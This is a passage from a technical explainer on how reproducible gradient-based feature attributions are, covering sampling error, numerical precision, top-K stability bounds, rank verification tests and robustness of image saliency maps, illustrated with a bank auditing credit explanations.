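A feature often has several derivatives, and a program must reduce them to one number. For a colour pixel, which has three, it can take the largest absolute value or add the absolute values up. Averaging absolute values differs from taking the absolute value of an average. For example, derivatives of 5 and −5 give 5 the first way and 0 the second. The EEG comparison averages absolute scores over time within each segment, then by subject, and then over the rounds of a cross-validation, so a description such as "mean attribution" would be too vague for someone to repeat the calculation.

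Text makes this choice harder to avoid. A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient has one derivative for each of them. Common reductions are the length (norm) of the gradient, the sum of its entries, and its dot product with the embedding, which extends gradient times input to tokens. With embeddings of just two numbers, the three reductions can each put a different token first:

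| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Sum | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (3, 3) | 4.24 | **6** | 0 |
| B | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | **3** |
| C | (0.5, 0) | (4, −4) | **5.66** | 0 | 2 |

One technical advantage of the dot product over the norm is that it does not change when the embeddings are rescaled and the next layer's weights compensate. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that the gradient with respect to the input depends only on the function a network computes, while gradients at internal activations also depend on how the weights express that function. Embeddings count as internal activations here. Suppose a linear layer takes the embedding as input, and we double one embedding entry for every token and halve the weights that multiply it. The predictions stay the same, but the derivative for that entry halves. This changes the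 norm but not the dot product, because the doubled entry cancels the halved derivative.

### Sampling error in SmoothGrad

Suppose the derivative for one feature has a standard deviation of $s$ from one noisy copy to the next. The copies are independent, so the average over $m$ of them has a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Halving the error takes four times as many copies. A sixteenfold increase from 50 copies to 800, the full range in the experiment of Bansal and colleagues, therefore reduces the error to a quarter.

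For a top-K list, the relevant error is that in the difference between two features near the cut-off. Say the fifth and sixth features have exact SmoothGrad scores of 0.31 and 0.30, and the difference between their derivatives has a standard deviation of 0.2 across noisy copies. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the chances are:

| Noisy copies | Standard error of the difference | One run puts them in the wrong order | Two runs disagree about the order |
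|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.028 | 36% | 46% |
| 800 | 0.007 | 8% | 14% |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | 2% | 4% |

With 50 copies, two runs disagree about fifth place nearly half the time. An input with a larger margin would need far fewer copies, so no single number of copies is right for every input.

Smoothing a method that already averages over a path multiplies the number of gradients to compute. As Myana and colleagues point out, each noisy copy requires its own set of path points. With 50 copies and 200 points, that is 10,000 gradients for one prediction, and cutting the sampling error to a quarter would take 160,000. Gradient SHAP, which draws a random baseline and a random point on the path for each sample, uses too few samples by default in Captum. The default is five, according to *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, which makes the error only about 2.2 times smaller than that of a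 single draw.

A fixed seed lets the auditor repeat the same draws and get the same list. This confirms that the bank's record is accurate, but it doesn't show that 50 copies were enough, because the same sampling error repeats. The auditor should therefore also try a few other seeds. A simple improvement is to use each noise vector twice, once added and once subtracted. The two errors cancel where the gradient changes roughly linearly over the neighbourhood.

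### Rounding and the order of additions

Even the plain gradient can vary slightly from run to run, because computers round numbers. Formats that store fewer digits round more coarsely. The 32-bit format fp32 stores 23 binary digits after the leading one, fp16 stores 10 and bf16 stores 7. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured how much a language model's logits moved for purely numerical reasons. The smallest change was 8 times larger in bf16 than in fp16, and 8,192 times larger in fp16 than in fp32. These are exactly the ratios expected from storing 3 and 13 fewer binary digits (2³ and 2¹³).

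Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 is 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that the split can depend on the shape of the batch. An applicant's gradient may therefore differ slightly when the program processes the record alone rather than with 63 others.

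Repeating the same batch does not always reproduce the same gradients. In the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used program for the attention layers of transformers, several processing units contribute to the gradient of each query (the vector with which a token looks up other tokens). According to *DASH* (2026), the conventional version adds these contributions in the order they arrive, which varies from run to run. Deterministic versions fix the order. *FoldAttention* (2026) found that the nondeterministic programs reproduced their gradients bit for bit on at most 8% of the model shapes it tested, while the deterministic ones always did. The deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 took 24% and 19% longer, which matters little for a single explanation. However, a difference in the last bit may be too small to change any ranking.

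Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, computed gradients for Gemma-4, a language model that also reads images, with respect to small trainable matrices in each layer. Repeating a calculation in fp32 gave an identical gradient, and repeating it in bf16 gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.9989. But on long prompts, the fp32 and bf16 gradients were almost unrelated in the lower third of the layers. For prompts with CT scans, their median similarity there was about 0.02, compared with 0.98 or more in the upper half. The lower-third median was −0.13 for text of about 2,260 tokens and about 0.7 for short text. An auditor who only repeats a bf16 calculation in bf16 would therefore miss the discrepancy between formats.

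The difference arose in the forward pass. An fp32 backward pass from bf16 hidden states still gave the bf16 gradient, so raising the precision of the backward pass alone would not help. The hidden states in the two formats differed by only about 1%, but for image prompts, relative noise of 0.01% was enough to push most gradients below a similarity of 0.9.

Lee found that on image prompts, the similarity between the bf16 and fp32 gradients with respect to the hidden states fell from 0.96 at layer 21 to 0.2 at layer 17. He did not compute attributions, but a gradient must pass through those layers to reach the input, so this model's saliency maps would probably differ between bf16 and fp32. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and another model, Qwen3.8-27B, was much less affected, with similarities of 0.67 to 0.93. Using fp32 does not guarantee an informative map either. On one prompt,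 a single dark patch near the edge of a scan, away from the lesion, accounted for 54% of the squared norm of the fp32 gradient at layer 11.

Most other studies measure outputs. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that 49 to 100% of generated texts diverged between formats, even though the model always chose the most probable token. It adds that software frameworks' determinism settings work within one format but don't affect differences between formats. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. None of these studies compares the top-K input features of an unchanged model across formats or repeated runs, so the effect of arithmetic on a top-K list has to be inferred.

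The closest comparison of top-K sets involves quantization, which rounds the stored weights themselves. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) rounded the weights of five image classifiers to 8 bits and compared the top 20% of pixels in their Grad-CAM maps with those from the original networks. The average Jaccard index was 0.88 for VGG19 and DenseNet161 but 0.47 for EfficientNet-B0. Random sets would score about 0.11. Because its weights have changed, a quantized network is strictly a different model, and an auditor needs the version that made the decision. For a network as small as the bank's, running both passes in fp32 takes very little compute.

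### What to record

Sarpong and Commey argue that studies should report the mathematical choices behind an attribution, such as the baseline and the path. To recompute a map, another party also needs the details of the program and the hardware:

| Setting | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model and input | A checksum of the exact weights, including any quantization; the input after preprocessing; confirmation that dropout was off |
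| Output | The class or token, and whether the program differentiated its logit, probability, log-probability or log-odds |
| Method | The name, the library and its version, and any change to the usual rules of the backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | The baseline as stored numbers after preprocessing; the number and spacing of the path points |
| SmoothGrad | The noise level and its units; the number of copies; the seed, or the noise itself |
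| Reduction to one score | Signed or absolute values; how the program combined channels, embedding entries and repeated samples, and in what order |
| Selection | $K$, the rule for ties, and the full list of scores without rounding |
| Arithmetic | The number format of the forward and backward passes; the attention program and its deterministic mode; the batch size and padding; the processor |

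## When errors in the scores cannot change the top-K set

Even if every setting is recorded, the auditor's recomputed scores may differ slightly from the bank's because of rounding or newly sampled noise. Whether the top-five list changes depends on how large these differences are compared with the gap between the fifth and sixth scores.

### The half-margin condition

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the original scores, $S$ their top-K set and $m > 0$ the margin. A second calculation gives the scores $a_i + e_i$. If $|e_i| < m/2$ for every feature, the top-K set is still $S$.

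To prove this, take any feature $i$ in $S$ and any feature $j$ outside it. Feature $i$ scores at least as high as the K-th feature and $j$ no higher than the next, so $a_i - a_j \ge m$. Therefore

$$(a_i + e_i) - (a_j + e_j) \ge m - |e_i| - |e_j| > m - \frac{m}{2} - \frac{m}{2} = 0$$

Every member of $S$ still scores above every feature outside it, so the set does not change. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an importance score for features that depend on each other, states the condition for each pair of features, which can swap order only if their true scores differ by at most $2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the largest possible error in either score.

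No constant above one half would guarantee that the top-$K$ set stays the same. For example, two features with scores 0.30 and 0.28 have a margin of 0.02 when $K = 1$. If the first score falls by 0.011 and the second rises by 0.011, they become 0.289 and 0.291. The top feature has changed, although each score moved by only 0.55 of the margin. The same construction works for any fraction above one half. At exactly one half, the features tie, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule.

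The proof covers errors from any source, including rounding, sampling and retraining, provided they can be bounded. But the set can stay the same even when scores move by far more than half the margin. For example, adding the same amount to every score or doubling every score never changes the set. Dividing each list of scores by its total before comparing the lists removes a difference in scale.

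Sometimes only the overall size of the error is known, as the Euclidean norm $\|e\| = \sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}$. The set then cannot change if

$$\|e\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The set can change only if the score of some feature $j$ outside $S$ reaches that of some feature $i$ inside it, which requires $e_j - e_i \ge m$. Since $(e_j - e_i)^2 \le 2(e_i^2 + e_j^2)$, the squared norm of the error must be at least $m^2/2$. This bound is tight, because lowering the K-th score by $m/2$ and raising the next by $m/2$ produces a tie with an error norm of $m/\sqrt{2}$.

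Checking both conditions is useful because either can hold when the other fails. If one score moves by $0.6m$ and no other score changes, the half-margin condition fails, but the norm condition holds because the norm is $0.6m$, below the limit of about $0.71m$. If 200 scores each move by $0.4m$, the norm is about $5.7m$, which exceeds the limit, but the half-margin condition holds.

### Random errors and the number of runs

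A Gaussian error can be arbitrarily large, so no margin makes a change impossible. A large margin only makes it improbable. Suppose the errors are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two errors has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\sigma$, so a given feature outside the set overtakes a given feature inside it with probability at most $1 - \Phi(m/(\sqrt{2}\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. There are $K(n-K)$ such pairs. The probability that at least one pair swaps is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

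$$P(\text{set changes}) \le K(n-K)\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\right]$$

A cruder bound starts from the half-margin condition. The set can change only if some score moves by at least $m/2$, and a Gaussian error does so with probability at most $2\exp(-m^2/(8\sigma^2))$. Over $n$ features this gives

$$P(\text{set changes}) \le 2n\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

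Call these the pair bound and the single-score bound. Take 200 features, $K = 10$, and a margin and standard deviation of 0.02 each. For a single run both bounds are far above 1, so they say nothing. Averaging $R$ independent runs divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{R}$. For a risk of at most 5%, the pair bound requires

$$1900\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{R/2}\right)\right] \le 0.05$$

This holds when $\sqrt{R/2} \ge 4.04$, so 33 runs are enough. The single-score bound requires $400\,e^{-R/8} \le 0.05$, or $R \ge 8\ln 8000 \approx 71.9$, so it needs 72 runs. If each run is a SmoothGrad map made from 50 noisy copies of the input, 33 runs use 1,650 copies.

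The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Runs for a 5% risk |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian errors, scores evenly spaced 0.02 apart | 6 |
| Independent Gaussian errors, any scores with a margin of 0.02 | 33 |
| Gaussian errors with any correlation, pair bound | 66 |
| Gaussian errors with any correlation, single-score bound | 72 |
| Independent errors of any distribution, Chebyshev's inequality | 76,000 |

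The pair bound uses the gap between the tenth and eleventh features for all 1,900 pairs. When scores are evenly spaced, almost all the risk comes from that one pair, and using each pair's actual gap reduces the number of runs to six.

The last row uses a result from *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026), which applies Chebyshev's inequality. The inequality requires the variances but not the shape of the distribution. It limits a pair's chance of swapping to the sum of the two variances divided by the squared gap. Summed over 1,900 pairs, this limit is $3800/R$, which falls to 0.05 at 76,000 runs. An average of many runs is usually close to Gaussian, so the number needed is probably closer to 33. But that figure relies on probabilities four standard deviations from the centre, where the Gaussian approximation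 is least reliable.

### Unknown margins, shared errors and crowded scores

In practice nobody knows the true margin, and the observed margin can overstate it. Suppose two features compete for tenth place and have the same true score. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the gap between them on one run averages $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.023. Someone who took this for the true margin would conclude that 33 runs were more than enough, although no number of runs can reliably rank two features with equal true scores. The leading feature probably scored higher because of a favourable error, which also widened the gap.

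With many features on each side, the bias can go the other way. If ten features tie at the top and 190 tie 0.2 below them, noise pushes the lowest of the ten down and the highest of the 190 up, so the observed margin on one run averages about 0.11 instead of 0.2. Choosing the set from one batch of runs and estimating the gaps from another avoids both problems. The errors in the second batch are independent of the choice, so the estimated gap between any two named features is unbiased.

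Errors in different features are often correlated. In SmoothGrad, for example, the derivatives of all features are computed from the same noisy copies of the input. If two features' errors have correlation $\rho$, their difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. The pair bound requires 17 runs instead of 33 if every pair across the boundary has a correlation of 0.5, and 50 runs if the correlation is −0.5. A program can record the difference between two features on every run and compute the standard deviation of those differences, without guessing $\rho$.

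Averaging also does not reduce an error that is the same on every run. Integrated Gradients with two path points chose the wrong top feature in the earlier example, and it would do so on every run. If such systematic errors can shift each score by up to $b$, the margin left for random error may be as small as $m - 2b$.

Crowding is often the hardest of these problems to overcome. Ten scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 are 0.044 apart, while 200 scores in the same range are only 0.002 apart. The required number of runs grows with the square of $\sigma/m$, so a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the margin is about 0.00002. With $\sigma = 0.02$, putting the two pixels at the boundary in the right order with 95% probability would take more than five million runs. An exact match between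 pixel sets is therefore usually impractical for a sampled method, and overlap is the more useful measure.

Near-ties can also change the top-K set when a network is retrained. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* reports that the top-three sets of its route-planning networks overlap by about half, and attributes this to stops with similar scores.

### Testing the set that came out on top

Rank verification is a family of statistical tests for whether the observed ranking matches the true one. The tests do not require knowing the margin beforehand, and they account for the ranking having been produced from the same data used to test it.

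Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, illustrate rank verification with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans. Donald Trump had 276 votes and Ted Cruz, the runner-up, had 214. If the two had equal support, each of their 490 votes would be like a coin toss, and the two-sided p-value for a lead this large is 0.006. Hung and Fithian prove that comparing the leader with the runner-up is enough to verify the leader, however many other candidates there are, because that comparison is the hardest to pass. The test must be two-sided because the data determine which candidate to test. If two candidates had equal support, a one-sided test at 5% would wrongly verify a leader 10% of the time, since it would be applied to whichever one was ahead.

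The procedure then compares each candidate with the next one down the list and stops at the first comparison that fails. In the poll it verified the first four places and stopped at the fifth, where two candidates had 36 votes each. The test also gives a lower confidence bound on the lead. By that bound, Trump's support was at least 7.5% higher than Cruz's in relative terms.

For Gaussian scores, Hung and Fithian's theorem requires equal variances. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example where the test fails because the variances differ. The variable with the highest mean is very noisy, and the other four are precise. When the noisy variable happens to come out low, the test compares two precise variables and returns a p-value of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for the wrong winner. At a nominal 5% level, the test makes such errors at least 34.4% of the time.

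Their solution is to compare the winner with every other variable, not just the runner-up. For observed scores $x_i > x_j$, the p-value is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1 - \Phi(z_{ij})}{1 - \Phi(t_{ij})}, \qquad z_{ij} = \frac{x_i - x_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}$$

The numerator is the ordinary one-sided p-value. The denominator adjusts for selection, where $t_{ij}$ is the lowest value of $z_{ij}$ at which feature $i$ would still have won. When feature $j$ is the runner-up, $t_{ij}$ is 0, so the denominator is one half and the p-value doubles. In the example, the comparison with the noisy variable gives a p-value of 0.42, so the test does not verify the wrong winner.

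To test a top-K set, with $K$ fixed in advance, a program computes $p_{ij}$ for every feature $i$ in the set and every feature $j$ outside it. It verifies the set only if all $K(n-K)$ p-values are at most $\alpha$, the accepted risk. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the probability of verifying a wrong set is then at most $\alpha$. This bound doesn't need the factor of 1,900 in the pair bound, because a wrong set contains at least one feature that doesn't belong, and that feature would have to pass its comparisons by chance. But the test may fail to verify a correct set.

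Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, apply these tests to attributions and estimate how many samples a pair of features needs:

$$R = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{x_i - x_j}\right)^2 (s_i^2 + s_j^2)$$

Here $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s score on one run, and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% risk. With a gap of 0.02 and both standard deviations at 0.02, the formula gives 7.7, which rounds up to eight runs. The 33 runs from the pair bound guarantee the right set in at least 95% of cases. With eight runs and a true gap of 0.02, the test verifies the set only about half the time, even if all other features are far from the boundary. If the test fails, more runs are needed.

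An auditor can't keep adding runs until the test passes, because each new attempt is another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker give two valid ways to continue. One replaces the p-value with a sequential test that remains valid after any number of runs but requires stronger evidence. The other discards the samples for the two features that failed the test and draws new ones, using the formula to choose how many. On one record from a census data set, the second method kept the first 100 samples for the top feature, marital status, because it led by a wide margin, and drew more for features whose rank was in doubt.

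The tests were run on neural networks trained on five tabular data sets, with two sampling methods for SHAP, 30 inputs per data set and 50 repetitions per input. The error rate never exceeded the chosen $\alpha$, but the tests often verified very little. On the German credit records, at a 5% risk, they could not confirm even the single top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants.

The proof assumes independent errors. KernelSHAP, a SHAP method, violates this assumption because it uses the same samples for all features, but its error rates still stayed controlled. Goldwasser and Hooker considered a test that accounts for correlation, but it would require an untestable assumption about the order of the true scores. Neither study tested gradients. The plain gradient has no sampling error to test. SmoothGrad averages independent draws, so the approach should work for it, though correlation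 between features is the main doubt.

The same test could be applied to retrained networks instead of runs. It would then verify the ranking of the average explanation, but individual networks could still produce different rankings.

### k-stability

A reader who receives a single run, not an average, needs to know how far the scores of neighbouring features overlap from one run to the next. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, repeat an explanation many times and treat each feature's scores as a distribution. For two features with densities $p$ and $q$, they define the distance

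$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

The distance between two features is the Jaccard distance between the areas under their curves. It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if the areas do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which all pairs among the top $k$ features are at least a threshold distance apart. The study uses a threshold of 0.9.

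If both distributions are Gaussian with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, the curves cross halfway between the means. The shared area is $2(1 - \Phi(z))$ and the combined area is $2\Phi(z)$, where $z = \Delta/(2\sigma)$. Hence

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}$$

For $\Delta = 2\sigma$ this is 0.81, below the threshold of 0.9. Reaching the threshold requires a gap of about $2.67\sigma$, at which two features swap on about 3% of single runs. In the example with 200 features, where the margin equals $\sigma$, the distance at the boundary is 0.55. Averaging 33 runs is enough to determine the top-K set in that example. But k-stability describes single runs, so it improves only if each reported explanation is an average.

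A k-stable ranking does not guarantee a stable top-$k$ set. Suppose four features have average scores of 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.29, with $\sigma = 0.03$. The threshold then requires gaps of at least 0.08. The gaps between the top three features are large enough, but the gap between the third and fourth is not, so $k = 3$. Yet the fourth feature outscores the third on about 41% of runs, which changes the top-three set. The reproducible set is the top two. When all features are equally noisy, $k$ is the rank of the first feature whose score is too close to the next one's, so it is safer to rely on the top $k - 1$. Conti, Parafita and Brando offer a version better suited to sets, which requires every selected feature's score to be far enough from the score of every feature left out.

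Unequal noise causes a different problem, which they acknowledge. If two features have the same average score but one is about twelve times as noisy as the other, the distance between them is above 0.9, because a narrow distribution and a wide one overlap little. Yet each feature is equally likely to rank above the other.

The tests covered SHAP, LIME and DiCE on four tabular data sets, with 50 runs for each of 50 inputs. LIME fits a simple model to predictions at random points around the input, and DiCE looks for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. With a random forest as the model, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME on 74 to 100% of inputs. In simulations with all true scores between 0 and 0.4, k-stability fell as the number of features grew, as would be expected from the shrinking margins.

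None of the three methods uses gradients. A plain gradient gives the same scores on every run, so every distance between unequal scores is 1 and k-stability is at its maximum however small the margin. SHAP's scores were also almost identical on every run for two of the data sets. k-stability is therefore informative for SmoothGrad but not for the plain gradient. It also differs from the stability in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), which concerns whether the prediction stays the same under changes to the selected features.

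### Where to place the cut

Instead of fixing $K$, a program can keep the fewest features that account for a set share of the total importance, say 80%. Conti, Daka and colleagues study this rule for non-negative scores that add up to 1. With average scores $\mu_1 > \mu_2 > \dots$ and a required share $\tau$, suppose the rule keeps $k$ features. Their Proposition 1 requires a margin $\delta$ on both sides of $\tau$:

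$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mu_i \ge \tau + \delta, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \mu_i \le \tau - \delta$$

According to the proposition, a run keeps $k$ features with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if the variances of the first $k$ scores sum to at most $\varepsilon\delta^2/2$. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to each of the two sums.

The proposition assumes that the scores are independent and that they always add up to 1. Both can hold only if the scores don't vary at all, since the variance of a sum of independent scores is the sum of their variances. The proof also adds up the features' scores in a fixed order, whereas the rule sorts them again on each run, which can make the sum of the top $k - 1$ larger than the proof allows.

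A simpler condition avoids both problems. If every score moves by less than $\delta/k$, the sum of any $k$ scores moves by less than $\delta$, and so does the largest such sum. The top $k$ scores therefore still add up to more than $\tau$, and the top $k - 1$ still add up to less than $\tau$. This keeps the number of selected features at $k$, but the set stays the same only if the errors also satisfy the half-margin condition at $k$. The rule can therefore never be more stable than fixing $K = k$ in advance.

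In an experiment with an 80% share and 50 runs per input, Conti, Daka and colleagues counted the inputs on which every run selected the same set as the average scores did. For LIME, this was 11 of 50 inputs in a heart-disease data set, five in each of the diabetes and customer-churn data sets, and none in a mobile-phone data set. For SHAP, it was 25 inputs for heart disease, 50 each for diabetes and customer churn, and 41 for mobile phones.

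Another option is to cut the ranking at the largest gap between consecutive scores. This gives the observed set the widest margin, but the position of the cut may change from run to run. If no score moves by more than $\eta$, the k-th highest score also moves by at most $\eta$, so each gap changes by at most $2\eta$. The largest gap $g_1$ is guaranteed to remain larger than the second largest $g_2$ only if $\eta < (g_1 - g_2)/4$.

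For the six scores 0.40, 0.25, 0.18, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Features kept | Set cannot change if every score moves by less than |
|---|---|---|
| $K = 1$, fixed in advance | 1 | 0.075 |
| $K = 3$, fixed in advance | 3 | 0.05 |
| $K = 5$, fixed in advance | 5 | 0.005 |
| Cut at the largest gap | 1 | 0.0125 |
| 80% of total importance | 3 | 0.01 |

The largest gap and $K = 1$ select the same feature here, but the gap rule tolerates only a sixth as much error, because a larger error could move the cut to the gap after the third feature. A poor choice of $K$ is worse than either adaptive rule, as $K = 5$ shows. A smaller set is not always safer. With LIME on the churn data, Conti, Parafita and Brando found that the top six features were separable from the rest on about 60% of inputs, but the top four on only about 30%.

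A sensible compromise is to look for a large gap in a few trial runs, set $K$ at that gap, and then check the set on new runs. The new runs matter because the largest of many observed gaps is probably large partly by chance. Fixing $K$ also keeps the sets the same size, so overlap and chance overlap remain well defined.

When a regulation or form letter fixes $K$, the boundary may fall on a near-tie that no reasonable number of runs can resolve. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) proposes an "inflated top-k", which includes the ordinary top $K$ and any other feature that a small change in the scores would bring clearly into the set. If the bank's fifth and sixth features score 0.310 and 0.309, the letter would list six reasons instead of choosing between the last two.

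## Noise in the input

Rounding an applicant's income to the nearest hundred dollars slightly changes the network's input and may also change the gradient. Whether the five top-ranked features change depends on the gap between the fifth and sixth saliency scores and on the network's curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes with the input.

### How far the input can move

Row $i$ of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate at which the $i$-th partial derivative changes as each feature moves. The norm of $H$ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Suppose this norm is at most $L$ everywhere within some distance of the input $x$. Then for any perturbation $\delta$ within that distance,

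$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\| \le L\|\delta\|$$

because the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance along the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The top-K set cannot change while the error in the scores has a norm below $m/\sqrt{2}$, so it survives every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The same radius applies when the scores are absolute values of derivatives, because the absolute values of two numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves do.

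Suppose the input features of the bank's network are in units of standard deviations, and one standard deviation of income is 20,000 dollars. The fifth and sixth scores are 0.31 and 0.30, and $L$ is 0.2. The radius is then 0.01 / (1.414 × 0.2), or about 0.035 standard deviations, which is about 700 dollars if only income changes. Rounding moves the income by at most 50 dollars, so it cannot change the list. If the scores were 0.310 and 0.309, the radius would be about 70 dollars, which is still more than the rounding error but leaves little room for other noise.

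The formula often gives a smaller radius than necessary because $L$ covers every feature at once. The gap between two particular features $i$ and $j$ changes at a rate of at most $\|H_i - H_j\|$, the norm of the difference between their rows of the Hessian, which is never more than $\sqrt{2}L$ and can be much less. For the earlier function $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, the scores are 4 and 3 and the Hessian has norm 2, so the general formula gives a radius of 0.35. Using the two rows, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, gives a radius of 1/2, which is exact because the order changes at $x_1 = 1.5$.

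Random noise is far less harmful than the worst perturbation of the same length. If each of $n$ input values receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the perturbation has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. But the gap between two scores changes with a standard deviation of only about $\sigma\|H_i - H_j\|$, provided the noise is small enough for the curvature to stay roughly constant. The worst perturbation of that length can therefore change a given gap about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as typical random noise. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, this factor is about 388. A map that passes a test with random noise may still change completely under a deliberately chosen perturbation.

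### Gradients that jump

ReLU networks have no finite $L$ in general. Within any region of inputs that switch on the same set of neurons, each logit is a linear function, so its gradient is constant and its Hessian is zero. At the boundary between two regions the gradient jumps. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$$

Its gradient is $(2, 3)$ when $x_1$ is below 1 and $(4, 3)$ when $x_1$ is above 1. At $x_1 = 0.999$ the Hessian is zero, so using $L = 0$ in the formula would give an infinite radius, even though raising $x_1$ by 0.002 changes the top feature.

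Inside one region the plain gradient of a logit is constant, so the distance to the nearest boundary is a valid radius. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) describes an earlier method that calculates this distance. In a large image network, which evaluates millions of ReLUs for each image, the nearest boundary tends to be very close.

One remedy is to replace each ReLU with the softplus function, which rounds off the corner:

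$$s_\rho(z) = \frac{1}{\rho}\ln(1 + e^{\rho z})$$

Its second derivative is at most $\rho/4$. With $\rho = 10$, the Hessian of the example has a norm of at most 5. At $x_1 = 0.8$ the scores are 2.24 and 3, so the formula guarantees that their order stays the same within a radius of 0.11. The order actually changes at a distance of 0.2. A smaller $\rho$ lowers the curvature further but makes the function differ more from the original network, whose predictions the explanation is meant to explain.

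Other components cause similar problems. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, point out that max-pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window, so noise that makes a neighbouring value the largest moves the gradient there. Attention layers are smooth, but no single bound on their sensitivity holds for all inputs, so any $L$ for a transformer has to be local. In a weather-forecasting network, noise that changed the prediction by only about 1% visibly changed the gradient map. Essafouri and colleagues argue that such noise shifts the highlighted areas sideways, and that averaging the shifted maps point by point, as SmoothGrad does, blurs them.

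### How often image explanations change

The problem became widely known in 2019, when Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou found that small changes to an image could greatly distort several kinds of gradient-based map while the network still predicted the same class. Levine and colleagues credit them with introducing top-K overlap as the measure of this effect. In the same year, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues traced the effect to curvature. Where the gradient turns sharply, a tiny change to the input is enough to alter it. Both teams chose their perturbations to disrupt the map, so their results do not show how often ordinary noise does so.

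Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested more ordinary changes on about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, made it 1.5 times brighter, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 (on a scale from 0 to 1), or compressed it as a JPEG at quality 40. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

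Two explanations were compared only if the network's top class stayed the same. This rule makes sense because an explanation should change when the prediction does. But it means each network's score comes from a different set of images, and a large drop in confidence still counts as an unchanged prediction.

The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives separate results for each change. On ImageNet, 70 to 73% of predictions did not change when noise was added. Rotation left 58 to 68% unchanged in the convolutional networks but only 36% in the transformer. Each of the other three changes left less than 0.1% unchanged in every network. This is hard to believe, since JPEG compression at quality 40 usually alters pixel values much less than noise of 0.15 does. It also conflicts with the paper's statement that the smallest group contained 553 pairs, because 0.1% of 40,000 ImageNet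 images is 40. An error in the evaluation program seems likely, so the scores for those three changes are best ignored.

The results for noise on ImageNet are more usable:

| | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions unchanged | 70.1% | 70.5% | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.822 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.613 | 0.768 |
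| Gradient SHAP | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.568 | 0.626 |
| LIME | 0.470 | 0.490 | 0.470 | 0.570 |

Each score is the average of SSIM, the Jaccard index for the top 100 values, and Spearman's correlation rescaled so that 0 becomes 0.5. The choice of method affected the scores more than the choice of network. Grad-CAM scored highest in every case, probably because its maps are coarse. In the convolutional networks, it computes values for a 7 by 7 grid and interpolates the pixels between them.

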